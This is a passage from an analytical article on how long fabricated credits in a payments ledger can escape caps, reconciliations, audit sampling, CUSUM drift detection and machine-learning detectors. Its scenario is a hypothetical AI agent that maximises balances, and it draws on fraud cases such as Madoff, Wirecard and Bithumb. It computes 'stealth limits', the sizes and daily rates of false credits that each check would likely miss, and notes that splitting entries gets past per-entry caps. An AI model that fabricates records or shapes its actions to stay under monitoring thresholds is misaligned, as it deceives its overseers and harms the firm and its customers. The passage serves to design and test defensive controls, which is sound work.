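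The code is also self-regulation, and 동아일보 cautions that its effect will depend on each exchange's willingness and ability to apply it. 김 reports in *해킹 의심 단계서 입출금 차단…금융위, 가상자산업계에 '금융사 수준' 보안 주문* that the Commission intended to put its main measures into a new law on digital assets, which is still in preparation. Existing law lets an exchange block deposits and withdrawals over hacking only when a hack is evident. The Commission therefore decided to issue a letter assuring exchanges that, under certain conditions, they may also block them when they suspect a hack.

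### Daily checks for UK payment firms

The UK has chosen a longer interval for companies like the hypothetical one. Payment and electronic-money firms must safeguard their customers' money so that customers can get it back if the firm fails. *PS25/12*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set out stricter rules intended to reduce shortfalls in that money. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes changes to the safeguarding regime for payments and e-money* (2025) gives 7 May 2026 as the date they would take effect, and Herrington Carmichael's *FCA reforms to the safeguarding regime for payments and e‑money firms* confirms that they did.

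Firms must now reconcile safeguarded funds every business day, according to the accounting firm RSM UK. The law firm Linklaters says they need not do so at weekends, on bank holidays or on days when relevant foreign markets are closed. A false credit entered after Friday's check may therefore go unchecked until Monday, and over Easter the gap lasts from Thursday to Tuesday. If staff carry differences forward, the long weekend does not raise the total that can stay hidden afterwards. But a balance far above the tolerance could last five days, compared with five minutes at a South Korean exchange that follows the country's new rules.

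Part of the difference may arise because an exchange can read its holdings from a blockchain at any hour, whereas a payment firm depends on records from banks, some of which don't settle payments at weekends. A firm that credits customers on Sundays could still compare the day's credits with incoming payment messages, or apply a lower aggregate cap until the next full reconciliation.

Linklaters also describes two exceptions to check for at a particular firm. A firm may use a different reconciliation method if it meets certain conditions, including approval from an independent auditor, and its maximum then depends on that method's tolerance and interval. A firm also needs no external safeguarding audit if it has not had to safeguard more than £100,000 at any time in the previous 53 weeks, so there would be no such audit that could detect a false credit that passes the internal reconciliation.

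## Estimating how detection grows with size

Caps and reconciliations have fixed thresholds. Audit samples and anomaly detection find a false credit only with some probability, which usually rises with the false total, so no single amount marks the point of detection. To state a stealth limit for these controls, the person checking the ledger must choose a probability of detection as well as a period. For example, the limit could be the largest total that has an even chance of going undetected for a year.

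None of the statistical sources below deals with agents that fabricate balances, so applying their formulas to the hypothetical payments company, which holds $10 billion in one million accounts, is an inference.

### Sampling dollars instead of accounts

An auditor cannot trace every balance to its source, so she examines a sample. Auditors often draw dollars at random rather than accounts. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, describes this method, also known as dollar-unit sampling. The auditor in effect numbers every recorded dollar from one to 10 billion, picks some of the numbers at random, and examines each account that contains one of those dollars. An account holding $5 million is 500 times as likely to be selected as one holding $10,000.

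If *M* is the total of the false credits and *B* is the recorded total of all balances, a single draw misses the false dollars with probability 1 − *M*/*B*. The chance that *n* draws hit at least one of them is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *M*/*B*)^*n*

The table gives this chance for a single sample of 300 dollars, and for a new sample of 300 every month for a year.

| False total | 300 dollars, once | 300 dollars a month for a year |
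|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3% | 30% |
| $5 million | 14% | 83% |
| $10 million | 26% | 97% |
| $100 million | 95% | over 99.9% |

A sample of 300 gives an auditor a 95% chance of finding an error of 1% of the balances. Finding an error of $5 million, the materiality worked out earlier for this company, with the same probability would take about 6,000 sampled dollars. The formula also gives a stealth limit, the size at which a false total has an even chance of escaping detection. This is about 0.69*B*/*n*, or $23 million for the single sample and $1.9 million for the twelve monthly ones. Each month's sample is drawn anew, so it can catch an entry that earlier samples missed, unlike a daily check that misses the same entry every time.

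Splitting the false total among accounts does not change this result. Ten million false dollars are 0.1% of the ledger whether they are in two accounts or ten thousand. Splitting the total can, however, get it past limits on single entries and single accounts, which is a good reason to combine those limits with sampling by value.

An auditor who samples accounts rather than dollars is much less likely to find large fabricated balances. Suppose $100 million in false credits fills 20 accounts to the $5 million cap. If the auditor draws 300 of the one million accounts at random, she has a 0.6% chance of picking any of the 20. Election auditors have the same difficulty when a few precincts may hold most of the miscounted votes. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) gives a formula for the number of items to draw, *N*(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*C*)), where *N* is the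 number of items, *C* is the number of corrupt ones, and *P* is the desired chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance of finding one of the 20 accounts, the auditor would have to examine about 139,000 accounts. She gets the same chance from 300 draws if she samples dollars. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) points out that weighting precincts by their possible error would bring election auditing much closer to financial auditing, where sampling by value is common.

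The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false dollar she draws. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish standard on audit sampling, uses the term non-sampling risk for the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for reasons other than which items were drawn. That risk could be large here. Auditors often check a balance by asking the account holder to confirm it, but the holder of an inflated account may be the agent's own operator, or may read the same false figure off the screen. Tracing the credits to incoming payments in the outside bank's records is safer. If the auditor recognises only half of the false dollars she draws, her chance of finding $100 million falls from 95% to 78%.

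She must also draw from the complete ledger, and the agent must not learn the selection early enough to change the accounts. She can meet both requirements by copying the ledger before she draws, provided the agent cannot write to the copy.

Sampling can also catch credits that pass a reconciliation because the agent debited an expense account or another customer's account to match. If the auditor samples the inflated account and looks for the payment behind the credit, she finds none.

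### Alerts on single entries

Auditors check a sample of a few hundred items after the fact. Software can check every entry as it arrives, but then the main difficulty is the number of false alarms.

Suppose the company records a million genuine entries a day, and their amounts are normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $25. An alert that flags entries more than four standard deviations above the mean has a threshold of $200. About 32 genuine entries a day would exceed it, each causing a false alarm. A threshold of three standard deviations would produce about 1,350 false alarms a day, and a threshold of five would produce about one every three and a half days. At four standard deviations, if one fabricated credit is also flagged that day, investigators would have to find it among about 33 alerts.

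The threshold therefore depends on how many alerts the staff can investigate. If they can handle ten a day, the company must set it at a level that about ten genuine entries exceed each day, because a lower threshold would produce alerts that nobody reads. The smallest entry that staff can count on examining is then about as large as the day's tenth-largest genuine entry. This holds for any distribution of amounts, but the size of that tenth-largest entry varies enormously from one distribution to another.

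When amounts are normally distributed, genuine entries become rarer so quickly as size increases that staffing hardly matters. Payments are rarely distributed this way. A few are thousands of times larger than the typical one, and statisticians call such data heavy-tailed. A simple model with the same mean of $100 is a power law in which the share of entries above an amount *x* is (33.33/*x*)^1.5 for *x* above $33.33.

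| Alerts that staff can investigate per day | Smallest visible entry, normal amounts | Smallest visible entry, heavy-tailed amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $193 | $15,500 |
| 32 | $200 | $33,000 |
| 10 | $207 | $72,000 |
| 1 | $219 | $333,000 |

A company that kept the $200 threshold with the heavy-tailed amounts would get 68,000 false alarms a day. Setting the threshold in standard deviations doesn't help either, because the theoretical standard deviation in this model is infinite, so the figure the company calculates from its records depends mostly on the few largest payments.

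Part of the tail exists because the ledger mixes large customers with small ones. A $15,000 credit is ordinary for the company as a whole but very unusual for an account that has never received more than $500. Comparing each entry with the history of its own account, or with similar accounts, can lower the threshold a lot, as separate caps for large customers did. But the history has to be genuine, and if the agent has been writing to an account for months, its own entries are part of the history used for comparison.

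Such an alert checks single entries, so it does not limit their sum. Fabricating $1 million takes only 5,000 credits of $200, which would raise the usual number of daily entries by 0.5%, so the company also has to watch daily totals.

### Adding up small deviations

Suppose that each day the company totals the credits posted to the accounts the agent can write to and subtracts the total it expected. In normal times the difference averages zero and varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation *σ* of $10,000. The agent then adds false credits of *δ* dollars a day.

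The company could raise an alarm whenever a single day's figure exceeds a set threshold, a rule known as a Shewhart chart. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for noticing a change in a stream of data, explains that this rule loses information because it ignores past observations. A threshold of $30,900 gives one false alarm in 1,000 days. With that threshold, a drift of $5,000 a day would last 208 days on average before an alarm and add just over $1 million.

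In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running sum instead, a method now called CUSUM. To look for a drift of $5,000 a day, the company would do the following each day:

1. Take the day's unexpected amount and subtract half the drift, $2,500.
2. Add the result to the running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it is negative.
3. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds about $97,500.

The subtraction keeps bringing the sum back towards zero while there is no drift. Once the false credits begin, the sum grows by an average of $2,500 a day and eventually crosses the threshold. This threshold again produces one false alarm in 1,000 days, but the average delay falls from 208 days to 31. The hidden total at the alarm is about $155,000.

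These figures come from closed formulas that Chronopoulou and Fellouris (2011), in *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes*, derive for noise that varies continuously. For a constant drift, the average number of days between false alarms, *γ*, and the average delay, *D*, are

*γ* = (2*σ*²/*δ*²)(e^*c* − *c* − 1)

*D* = (2*σ*²/*δ*²)(e^−*c* + *c* − 1)

where *c* is the alarm threshold on a standardised scale. The company chooses *γ*, finds *c* from the first equation and puts it into the second. Daily data would shift the results a little.

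Textbooks often use a shorter approximation, *D* ≈ 2*σ*² ln *γ*/*δ*², which is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. With *γ* at 1,000 days, it gives 55 days and $276,000 for a drift of $5,000 a day, well above the true averages. For $1,000 a day, it gives 1,382 days and $1.38 million. That delay can't be right, because it is longer than the 1,000 days the company would wait for an alarm if there were no false credits. The table uses the full formulas, with *c* set separately for each drift.

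| False credits per day | Average days to an alarm | Hidden total at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | $105,000 |
| $5,000 | 31 | $155,000 |
| $2,500 | 83 | $209,000 |
| $1,000 | 243 | $243,000 |
| $200 | 682 | $137,000 |

A slower drift hides a larger total until the rate falls to about $1,000 a day. Below that rate the total shrinks, but this should give the company little comfort. At $200 a day the alarm comes after 682 days, compared with 1,000 days when nothing is wrong, so it is largely due to chance. The total stays small only if the investigators treat what looks like another false alarm as real and find the credits.

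These delays are averages, and single cases vary widely. Xie and colleagues plot one example in which the mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the same ratio as $1,000 a day against noise of $10,000. Their CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the shift. By the formulas above, the average delay at their threshold would be about 227 observations, so this alarm came early by chance. Halving the threshold produces a false alarm long before the shift.

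The company also doesn't know the drift in advance. *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model* (Hadjiliadis and Poor, 2007) gives a run-length function that also works when the actual drift differs from the one the detector was built for. If the company sets its CUSUM for $5,000 a day and the agent adds $1,000, the average delay is 327 days instead of the 243 days under the best possible setting. The hidden total is then $327,000, about a third more than under the best setting. With the CUSUM set for $5,000, no other steady rate would make the average total much larger.

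A better statistical method would not improve much on this. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rare. Chronopoulou and Fellouris recount later proofs that CUSUM is exactly optimal for a constant drift in continuous noise of this kind. To find the credits sooner, the company would have to accept more false alarms, forecast its daily credits better to reduce the noise, or use evidence from outside the daily totals.

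### Why the hidden total grows with the square root of time

The limit on slow growth comes from the way random variations add up. Over *T* days the variances of independent daily figures add, so the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of *σ*√*T*. The false credits contribute *δT*. If investigators act once the sum is *z* standard deviations above its expected value, the false credits can typically stay below that point while

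*δT* < *zσ*√*T*

The largest total that can stay hidden is therefore *zσ*√*T*, which grows with the square root of time. With *z* = 3 and *σ* = $10,000, it is $300,000 after 100 days and $600,000 after 400, so the average amount that can be hidden per day falls from $3,000 to $1,500.

CUSUM follows the same rule, with the interval between false alarms, *γ*, in place of *T*. The two formulas above give a maximum average hidden total of about 0.77*σ*√*γ*. For a steady drift, this maximum is $243,000 if the company tolerates a false alarm every 1,000 days and $486,000 if it tolerates one every 4,000 days.

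Both results require the daily variations to be independent, but in a growing business they often aren't, because one good week for deposits tends to follow another. Chronopoulou and Fellouris also treat noise with long memory, measured by the Hurst index, *H*. The typical size of the accumulated noise grows as *T*^*H*, and *H* is 0.5 for independent noise. If *H* were 0.8, a total three standard deviations above normal after 250 days would be about $2.5 million instead of $474,000. Removing seasonal patterns and known growth before running the test therefore helps more than refining the test.

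A reconciliation avoids this growth if staff carry differences forward. Genuine differences mostly cancel out, because a payment in transit on Monday has usually arrived by Wednesday, so the tolerance need not grow with time. This kind of level check therefore limits the size of a false total, whereas flow checks slow its growth.

Whether the flow check or the reconciliation limits the agent depends on the noise. With *σ* at $10,000, the three-standard-deviation limit on the accumulated flow takes about 1,100 days to reach $1 million, and until then the flow check is the stricter of the two. With *σ* at $100,000, it reaches $1 million after 11 days, and from then on only the reconciliation limits the total. A flow check can also stop slowing the growth altogether if the software regularly recalculates the expected amount from recent data, because a steady drift then becomes part of that amount.

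If staff clear small differences every day, their reconciliation becomes a flow check, which could let through $250 million a year in the earlier example. Running a CUSUM on the cleared amounts would restore much of the protection. If genuine differences averaged zero and varied independently with a standard deviation of $300,000, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm in 1,000 days would let a steady drift hide at most about $7.3 million on average. Applying the $1 million tolerance to a running total is stricter, but random differences alone would push it past $1 million within a few weeks.

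### What learned detectors achieve on accounting ledgers

The calculations so far use only amounts. Machine-learning systems can also use data on who made an entry, at what hour and between which accounts, so in principle they could detect a false credit of ordinary size. Published tests have measured how often they do so on planted examples.

In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) generated a year of accounts for a fictional garden-tool trader and altered 573 of the 51,076 entries. They compared standard audit rules, such as listing the largest amounts and the entries made at weekends, with machine-learning detectors. These included an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal entries and flags any entry it reconstructs badly. They also included an isolation forest, which flags entries that a few random splits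 of the data separate from the rest. The percentages in the table were calculated from the study's counts.

| Method | Altered entries found | False alarms, as a share of normal entries |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rules | 100% | 19.8% |
| Autoencoder | 24% | 0.7% |
| Isolation forest | 97% | 11.0% |
| Isolation forest that also uses the rule results | 100% | 3.7% |

The perfect scores mean less than they seem to, because the researchers placed every altered entry among those that the rules already selected. The false-alarm rates are more informative. At the payments company, which has a million entries a day, a rate of 3.7% would produce 37,000 false alarms daily. Even the autoencoder, which missed three-quarters of the altered entries, would produce about 7,400. A company whose staff can investigate 32 alerts a day would have to raise either detector's threshold far above the level used in the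 test, so it would find fewer of the false credits.

A stricter test fixes the number of entries an auditor will read and counts the anomalies among them. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) applies this test to nine detectors that learn without labelled examples. It uses four real company ledgers with inserted anomalies and a public artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of them anomalies. On the public ledger, the best detector at a budget of 1,000 entries was a nearest-neighbour method, which ranks an entry by its distance from the most similar ones. Its first 1,000 entries contained 215 anomalies, a recall of 25%, with about 0.8% of the normal entries flagged. The public ledger comes from the lead author's group and also simulates a garden-tool trader, so its agreement with the earlier study is not independent confirmation.

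The detectors often ranked rare but harmless entries near the top. For five of the nine detectors, at least 96 of the 100 top-ranked entries on the public ledger were legitimate postings to seldom-used accounts, such as rent or wages. On the largest real ledger, 98 of the 100 top-ranked entries were anomalies for three detectors, but nearly all of those were postings to an account that had never appeared before. Detectors that score well in this way offer little protection against an agent that credits an existing account.

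Size affected detection within the range the researchers tested. The nearest-neighbour method found fewer anomalies when they reduced the inserted amounts and payment delays from five times the ledger's 99.9th percentile to the percentile itself, and made the unusual account pairs less conspicuous. At the highest rate of contamination, the number of anomalies among its first 100 postings fell by 11, 24 and 36 on the three smaller ledgers. Even the smallest inserted amount was as extreme as the top thousandth of genuine entries, so these results don't show how often the method would detect an amount of ordinary size.

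The planted anomaly most like an unbacked credit is an entry that should settle an earlier transaction but refers to an unrelated one. The public ledger contained 20 such entries. All nine detectors missed nearly all of them within their first 1,000 results, and a model trained on labelled examples found none. After the main experiment, Gronewald and colleagues tried a simpler method. They compared each settling entry with the transaction it referred to and counted the fields that disagreed, which placed all 20 within the first 1,000 results. The detectors and the trained model had examined the ledger one line at a time, but the evidence was a mismatch between two entries. For a false credit, the corresponding comparison is with the incoming payment it is supposed to record, and a credit with no payment behind it fails that comparison as clearly at $50 as at $5 million.

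## Comparing the estimate with known errors and frauds

The calculations for caps, samples and running sums all imply that a large false balance is easier to find than a small one. If so, the largest false balances on record should have been found soonest. The table lists eight well-known cases, though their amounts are not strictly comparable. Daiwa's is a trading loss hidden behind missing securities, Wirecard's is cash that the company claimed to own, and the others are mostly money, tokens or investments credited to somebody's account.

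| Case | False amount | Time until discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos, 2025 | $300 trillion in digital tokens | 22 minutes at most | Paxos identified the error itself |
| Citigroup, 2024 | $81 trillion | 90 minutes after posting | An employee noticed a problem with account balances |
| Bithumb, 2026 | 620,000 bitcoins, about $41 billion | 20 minutes | An employee looked at a test account |
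| Bitcoin, 2010 | 184 billion bitcoins | Hours | A developer saw the entry in the public ledger |
| Madoff, until 2008 | $64.8 billion | More than 15 years | Customers asked for money he did not have, and he confessed |
| Wirecard, until 2020 | €1.9 billion | About five years | Banks denied that they held the money |
| Daiwa, until 1995 | $1.1 billion | 11 or 12 years | The trader confessed |
| Synapse, until 2024 | $65 million to $96 million | Unknown | The company went bankrupt |

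### Enormous errors found within hours

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025). A payments employee missed the error, and so did an official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning. Ninety minutes after the credit reached the ledger, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later. The bank told Estrada that its controls had found the error promptly and would have stopped any money from leaving, but it did not confirm the amount.

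The two people who handled the entry missed the error despite its size. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, puts the bank's stock-market value at about $150 billion, so the credit was about 540 times the value of the company. A limit check set at any plausible amount would have blocked it. Lake also cites an internal report that counted 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. A near miss is a payment that the bank processed in the wrong amount but recovered. Errors of that size therefore got past the bank's first checks about once a month, though the count does not show how long each error lasted and excludes those below $1 billion.

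Paxos issues PYUSD, a PayPal-branded digital token meant to be worth one dollar. On 15 October 2025, the company mistakenly created 300 trillion tokens. The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025) valued all the PYUSD in circulation at $2.6 billion, less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount. Falk, in *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, thinks Paxos had intended to create 300 million. The token's program counts in millionths of a dollar, and an employee may have converted the amount into millionths before entering it in software that did the same conversion again. Falk could not see that software and inferred this explanation from the factor of a million between the two amounts.

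The blockchain record shows that Paxos destroyed the tokens 111 blocks, or about 22 minutes, later. The transactions were visible on a public website, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paxos Mistakenly Issues $300 Trillion of PayPal Stablecoin* (2025), so anyone could have seen the tokens in the meantime. Falk suggests limiting how many tokens anyone can create in one transaction or in a given period, which would cap both single entries and their sum.

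Bithumb's mistaken reward, which led to the Korean rule changes described earlier, totaled 620,000 bitcoins. The exchange's last quarterly report listed holdings of 42,794 bitcoins, all but 175 of them belonging to customers, according to Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026). The false credit was more than 14 times the reported holdings.

Press accounts disagree about what Bithumb meant to pay. Financial News reports that 249 winners were to share 620,000 won, or about $420. The Asia Business Daily's *I Wish A Mistake Like This Happened To Me*, citing the Yonhap news agency, reports that each winner was to receive 620,000 won. An early Financial News article, *Bithumb's '60 Trillion Won Bitcoin' Misallocation Incident* (2026), instead describes 695 people who received 2,000 bitcoins each.

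Only a shared total of 620,000 won fits the number of bitcoins paid. The employee confused the unit, so the number of bitcoins paid should equal the number of won intended. A reward of 620,000 won for each of the 249 recipients would have become about 154 million bitcoins, and 695 payments of 2,000 won would have become 1.39 million bitcoins. The Korea Times (2026) also reports 249 recipients and about 620,000 bitcoins, based on data that the regulator and the exchanges submitted to a member of parliament.

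The conflicting times mostly refer to different events. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) puts the payout at around 7 p.m. on 6 February. Bithumb said it noticed the error at 7:20 p.m., and it suspended trading and withdrawals about 15 minutes later, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026). The Investor's *Mistaken credits briefly sent bitcoin prices plunging* reports that the exchange had frozen the affected accounts by 7:40 p.m. Bithumb therefore discovered the error about 20 minutes after the payout and contained it within 35 to 40 minutes.

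That speed was partly luck. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* reports a Bank of Korea finding that Bithumb's fraud detection system had not worked properly. An employee came across the error while checking a test account for the promotion. The exchange's daily reconciliation would not have caught it until the next day.

Some recipients sold 1,788 of the bitcoins, which briefly pushed the price on Bithumb down from about 98 million won to 81 million. The fall would probably have alerted staff before long even if nobody had looked at the test account. If every recipient had kept the bitcoins, as a balance maximiser would, the price would not have fallen, and the false balances might well have lasted until the next reconciliation.

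In the Bitcoin case of August 2010, somebody created the false balance on purpose. A transaction paid about 92 billion bitcoins to each of two addresses, although the system's rules allow only 21 million ever to exist. Bitcoin's software checks that a transaction does not pay out more than it takes in, but the sum of the two payments exceeded the largest number the software could store, so it wrapped round to slightly less than zero and passed the check. A developer noticed the entry in the public ledger. Within hours the project released corrected software that rejected the transaction, and the network soon abandoned the version of the ledger containing it. The correction included a cap on single amounts, which would have stopped the false payments.

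### False totals that lasted for years

Toshihide Iguchi traded US government bonds at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank. To cover his losses, he sold bonds that the bank owned or held for customers, and forged documents to hide the sales. The bank's records still listed the bonds he had sold. The Federal Reserve's *In the Matter of The Daiwa Bank, Limited* (1995), an order issued jointly with New York's banking regulator, put the loss at about $1.1 billion. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, dated the trading that caused the loss to 1983 through 1995. Early press reports described some 30,000 trades over 11 years, while the Los Angeles Times' *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (1995) reported that Iguchi admitted to 12 years.

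Daiwa admitted at a press conference that Iguchi supervised both his own trading and the accounting operations that should have monitored it (Los Angeles Times, 1995). No one uncovered the loss until he reported it himself. Daiwa's president received Iguchi's letter of confession in July 1995, according to American Banker's *Daiwa Said to Cover Up $1B Trading Loss*. Another FDIC document records that senior managers then hid the loss from US authorities for almost two more months, and that managers at the branch had deceived bank examiners about its trading in 1992 and 1993.

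Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, sent his customers statements listing shares that he never bought. US prosecutors said that the statements for November 2008 showed about $64.8 billion in some 4,800 accounts, and that his firm held only a small fraction of that amount. Madoff told the court that the fraud began in the early 1990s, but prosecutors said it began earlier. It ended in December 2008, after customers asked to withdraw billions of dollars that he did not have.

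Madoff's firm managed the investments, reported the trades and kept custody of the shares, so customers had no separate record to compare with their statements. The SEC could have obtained one. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never verified his trading with an independent third party.

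The inspector general showed how easily they could have done so by checking the records of the Depository Trust Company, the central record-keeper for US shares. At the end of January 2005, one fund that invested through Madoff believed it had about $2.5 billion in shares of large American companies, but the depository's records for that date showed less than $18 million of those shares in Madoff's account.

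Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines, about a quarter of its total assets. In June 2020 both banks said that false documents had been used to confirm the accounts, and the Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. Prosecutors in Munich alleged that the company had published false accounts since 2015.

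Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee to confirm earlier balances at a bank in Singapore, instead of asking the bank directly. EY had therefore compared the ledger with nominally external records that Wirecard had helped supply.

Synapse, an American company, connected consumer finance apps to banks. The banks held customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the ledger of each customer's share. After Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, the court-appointed trustee found that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. That was roughly a quarter to a third of the customers' money, far more than any sensible reconciliation tolerance would allow. Synapse and its partner banks blamed each other. The shortfall may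 have come from poor records and misplaced funds rather than deliberate false credits, and nobody has publicly established when it began.

### Size against access to an independent record

In the eight cases, larger false totals were not consistently caught sooner. Madoff's was about one and a half times the dollar value of Bithumb's, yet it lasted more than 15 years, while Bithumb's lasted 20 minutes. Madoff's total grew gradually, so it was much smaller in the early years, but the depository's records show that it was already in the billions almost four years before he confessed. The smallest total in the table, Synapse's, was discovered only when the company failed.

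The prediction still fails when the false total is measured as a share of the ledger, because almost everything on Madoff's statements was false. The sampling formula given earlier implies that tracing a single randomly chosen dollar to the central depository would almost certainly have exposed him. At Wirecard, where the missing cash was a quarter of total assets, a random sample of ten euros would have had a 94% chance of including at least one false euro.

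Those chances assume that the record used for comparison is genuine. Let *M* be the false total, *B* the recorded total and *q* the chance that a check on a false dollar uses a genuine record. A single draw reveals the fraud with probability *qM*/*B*. A larger false total therefore reduces the number of comparisons needed, but if the person who made the false entry also supplies the record, *q* is zero and no value of *M* will lead to detection.

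The short-lived cases suggest that a large error is easy to recognise when the surrounding records are honest. They are weaker evidence that checking against independent records exposes errors quickly, because Citigroup's employee noticed the error in the bank's own balances and Bithumb's employee was looking at a test account. Of the eight cases, only Wirecard clearly came to light because an outside record contradicted the books while the company was still operating. Madoff and Iguchi both confessed. The best-supported conclusion is that very large false totals survived for years where nobody consulted an independent record.

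Statistics on ordinary workplace fraud suggest the same conclusion. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases its members have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000 and a median duration of 12 months.

| Duration before detection | Median loss |
|---|---|
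| Up to 6 months | $40,000 |
| 7 to 12 months | $100,000 |
| 13 to 18 months | $150,000 |
| 19 to 24 months | $168,000 |
| 25 to 36 months | $250,000 |
| 37 to 48 months | $429,000 |
| 49 to 60 months | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | $1,115,000 |

Frauds detected later tend to involve larger losses, but this does not refute the prediction, because a thief with five years can steal more than one with six months. A better test is whether thieves who steal faster are caught sooner. ACFE's figures for different kinds of perpetrator allow a rough version of this test.

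| Perpetrator | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months |
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |

Groups of three or more took almost six times as much as people acting alone, over the same median time. Owners and executives stole more than three times as fast as ordinary employees and went undetected for almost three times as long. This is probably because groups can get round a rule that requires two people to approve a payment, and executives can overrule the staff who check them. The categories also differ in other ways, such as the size of the budgets each can reach, so the figures do not isolate the effect of control over records. They do show that stealing faster does not reliably lead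 to earlier detection.

The comparison with executives suggests checking an AI agent's permissions before the size of its entries. An agent that can post credits but cannot edit the bank statements or the reconciliation resembles a junior employee. If it can also edit those, its position is closer to Iguchi's, and a low cap on each entry would be a poor substitute for removing that access.

### How people discover fraud

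In ACFE's data, formal comparisons of records revealed only a minority of the frauds. Tips revealed 43%, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Tips, internal audit and management review together revealed more than 70%, and all other methods, including account reconciliation and automated monitoring, revealed the rest. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

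Much of this would help less against a balance maximiser, whose false credits give customers and vendors nothing to complain about. Colleagues often suspect a human fraudster because of how he behaves. In ACFE's cases, 84% of perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. ACFE associates one such sign, refusing to take holidays, with large losses, and Time's *A Blown Billion* reports that Iguchi took few holidays and only for several days at a time. Never taking a day off is normal for an AI agent, so it wouldn't serve as a warning sign. A company could get a benefit similar to that of compulsory leave by periodically having a separate person or system review the agent's accounts while the agent has no access to them.

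ACFE also found that organisations which searched for fraud, for example by reconciling accounts or monitoring activity, could uncover it up to four times faster than those that waited to hear from the police or found it by accident. This association may not be causal, because organisations that search actively may also be better run. But it is encouraging for a company that cannot count on tips, because it can still run active checks.

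Some people also tamper with reconciliations to hide a fraud. In ACFE's data, 7% of cases involved forced or altered reconciliations, 6% involved forced or altered account balances, and 39% involved creating false physical documents. Human fraudsters often need paper documents to persuade other people, but an agent with write access to two systems might not need any documents.

### What the known cases leave out

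Every case here eventually came to light. Suppose that people discover half of all frauds within a year and never discover the other half. A survey of investigated frauds would show a median duration of less than a year and omit the other half entirely. ACFE warns that its data does not represent every fraud. The average time to detection among known cases is therefore probably too short an estimate for all false balances, and more data on discovered cases would not correct it.

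News coverage adds a bias towards large amounts. Kim (2026) reports in *Bithumb ‘ghost coin’ incident happened two more times* that, after the February error, Bithumb's chief executive told parliament an internal review had found two earlier mistaken payouts. He described them as very small and said the exchange had recovered them. Korea's two financial regulators had reviewed or examined Bithumb six times between 2021 and 2025 without identifying the weakness in its systems. Few outsiders would have heard of the small payouts without the enormous one. Similarly, Citigroup's near misses became public because a newspaper saw an internal report.

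False totals small enough to pass every routine check would be the most useful cases for estimating a stealth limit, but they are the least likely to appear in any collection. The known cases show that very large false totals have sometimes passed routine checks, but not how large a total usually can be and still pass.

Most of the brief cases were also accidents. The employees at Citigroup, Paxos and Bithumb were not hiding anything and had every reason to correct the mistake once they recognised it. An agent that wanted its false credit to last would have reason to conceal it. The times of 20 to 90 minutes therefore show how fast an institution can respond to an undisguised error, and would be too optimistic as a forecast for a concealed one. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* compares Bithumb's error with one at Samsung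 Securities in 2018, when a similar confusion of units credited employees with 2.8 billion shares that did not exist. In both cases, some recipients sold the false assets and the price fell, a disruption that an untouched balance would not cause.

Human fraudsters also need money they can use, either to spend, as the Carbanak gang did, or to keep a fraud going, as Madoff did when he paid withdrawals. Madoff's customers had deposited, net of withdrawals, less than a third of the $64.8 billion shown on their final statements. The rest was mostly invented profit, which caused him no difficulty as long as customers did not withdraw it. A balance maximiser's credits would all be invented and left in the account.

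## Deciding when a brief, very large balance is worth detection

For a balance maximiser, the 90 minutes before Citigroup's staff noticed the $81 trillion credit might count as a success. Such an agent has a reason to stay below the stealth limit only if it prefers a small, lasting balance to a huge one that accountants soon remove.

Suppose an agent can either keep $1 million in false credits hidden for ten years or write $1 billion in false credits that the next daily check will find. The company will then remove the credits and cut off the agent's access to the ledger. Which option the agent prefers depends on how its objective turns a history of balances into a score.

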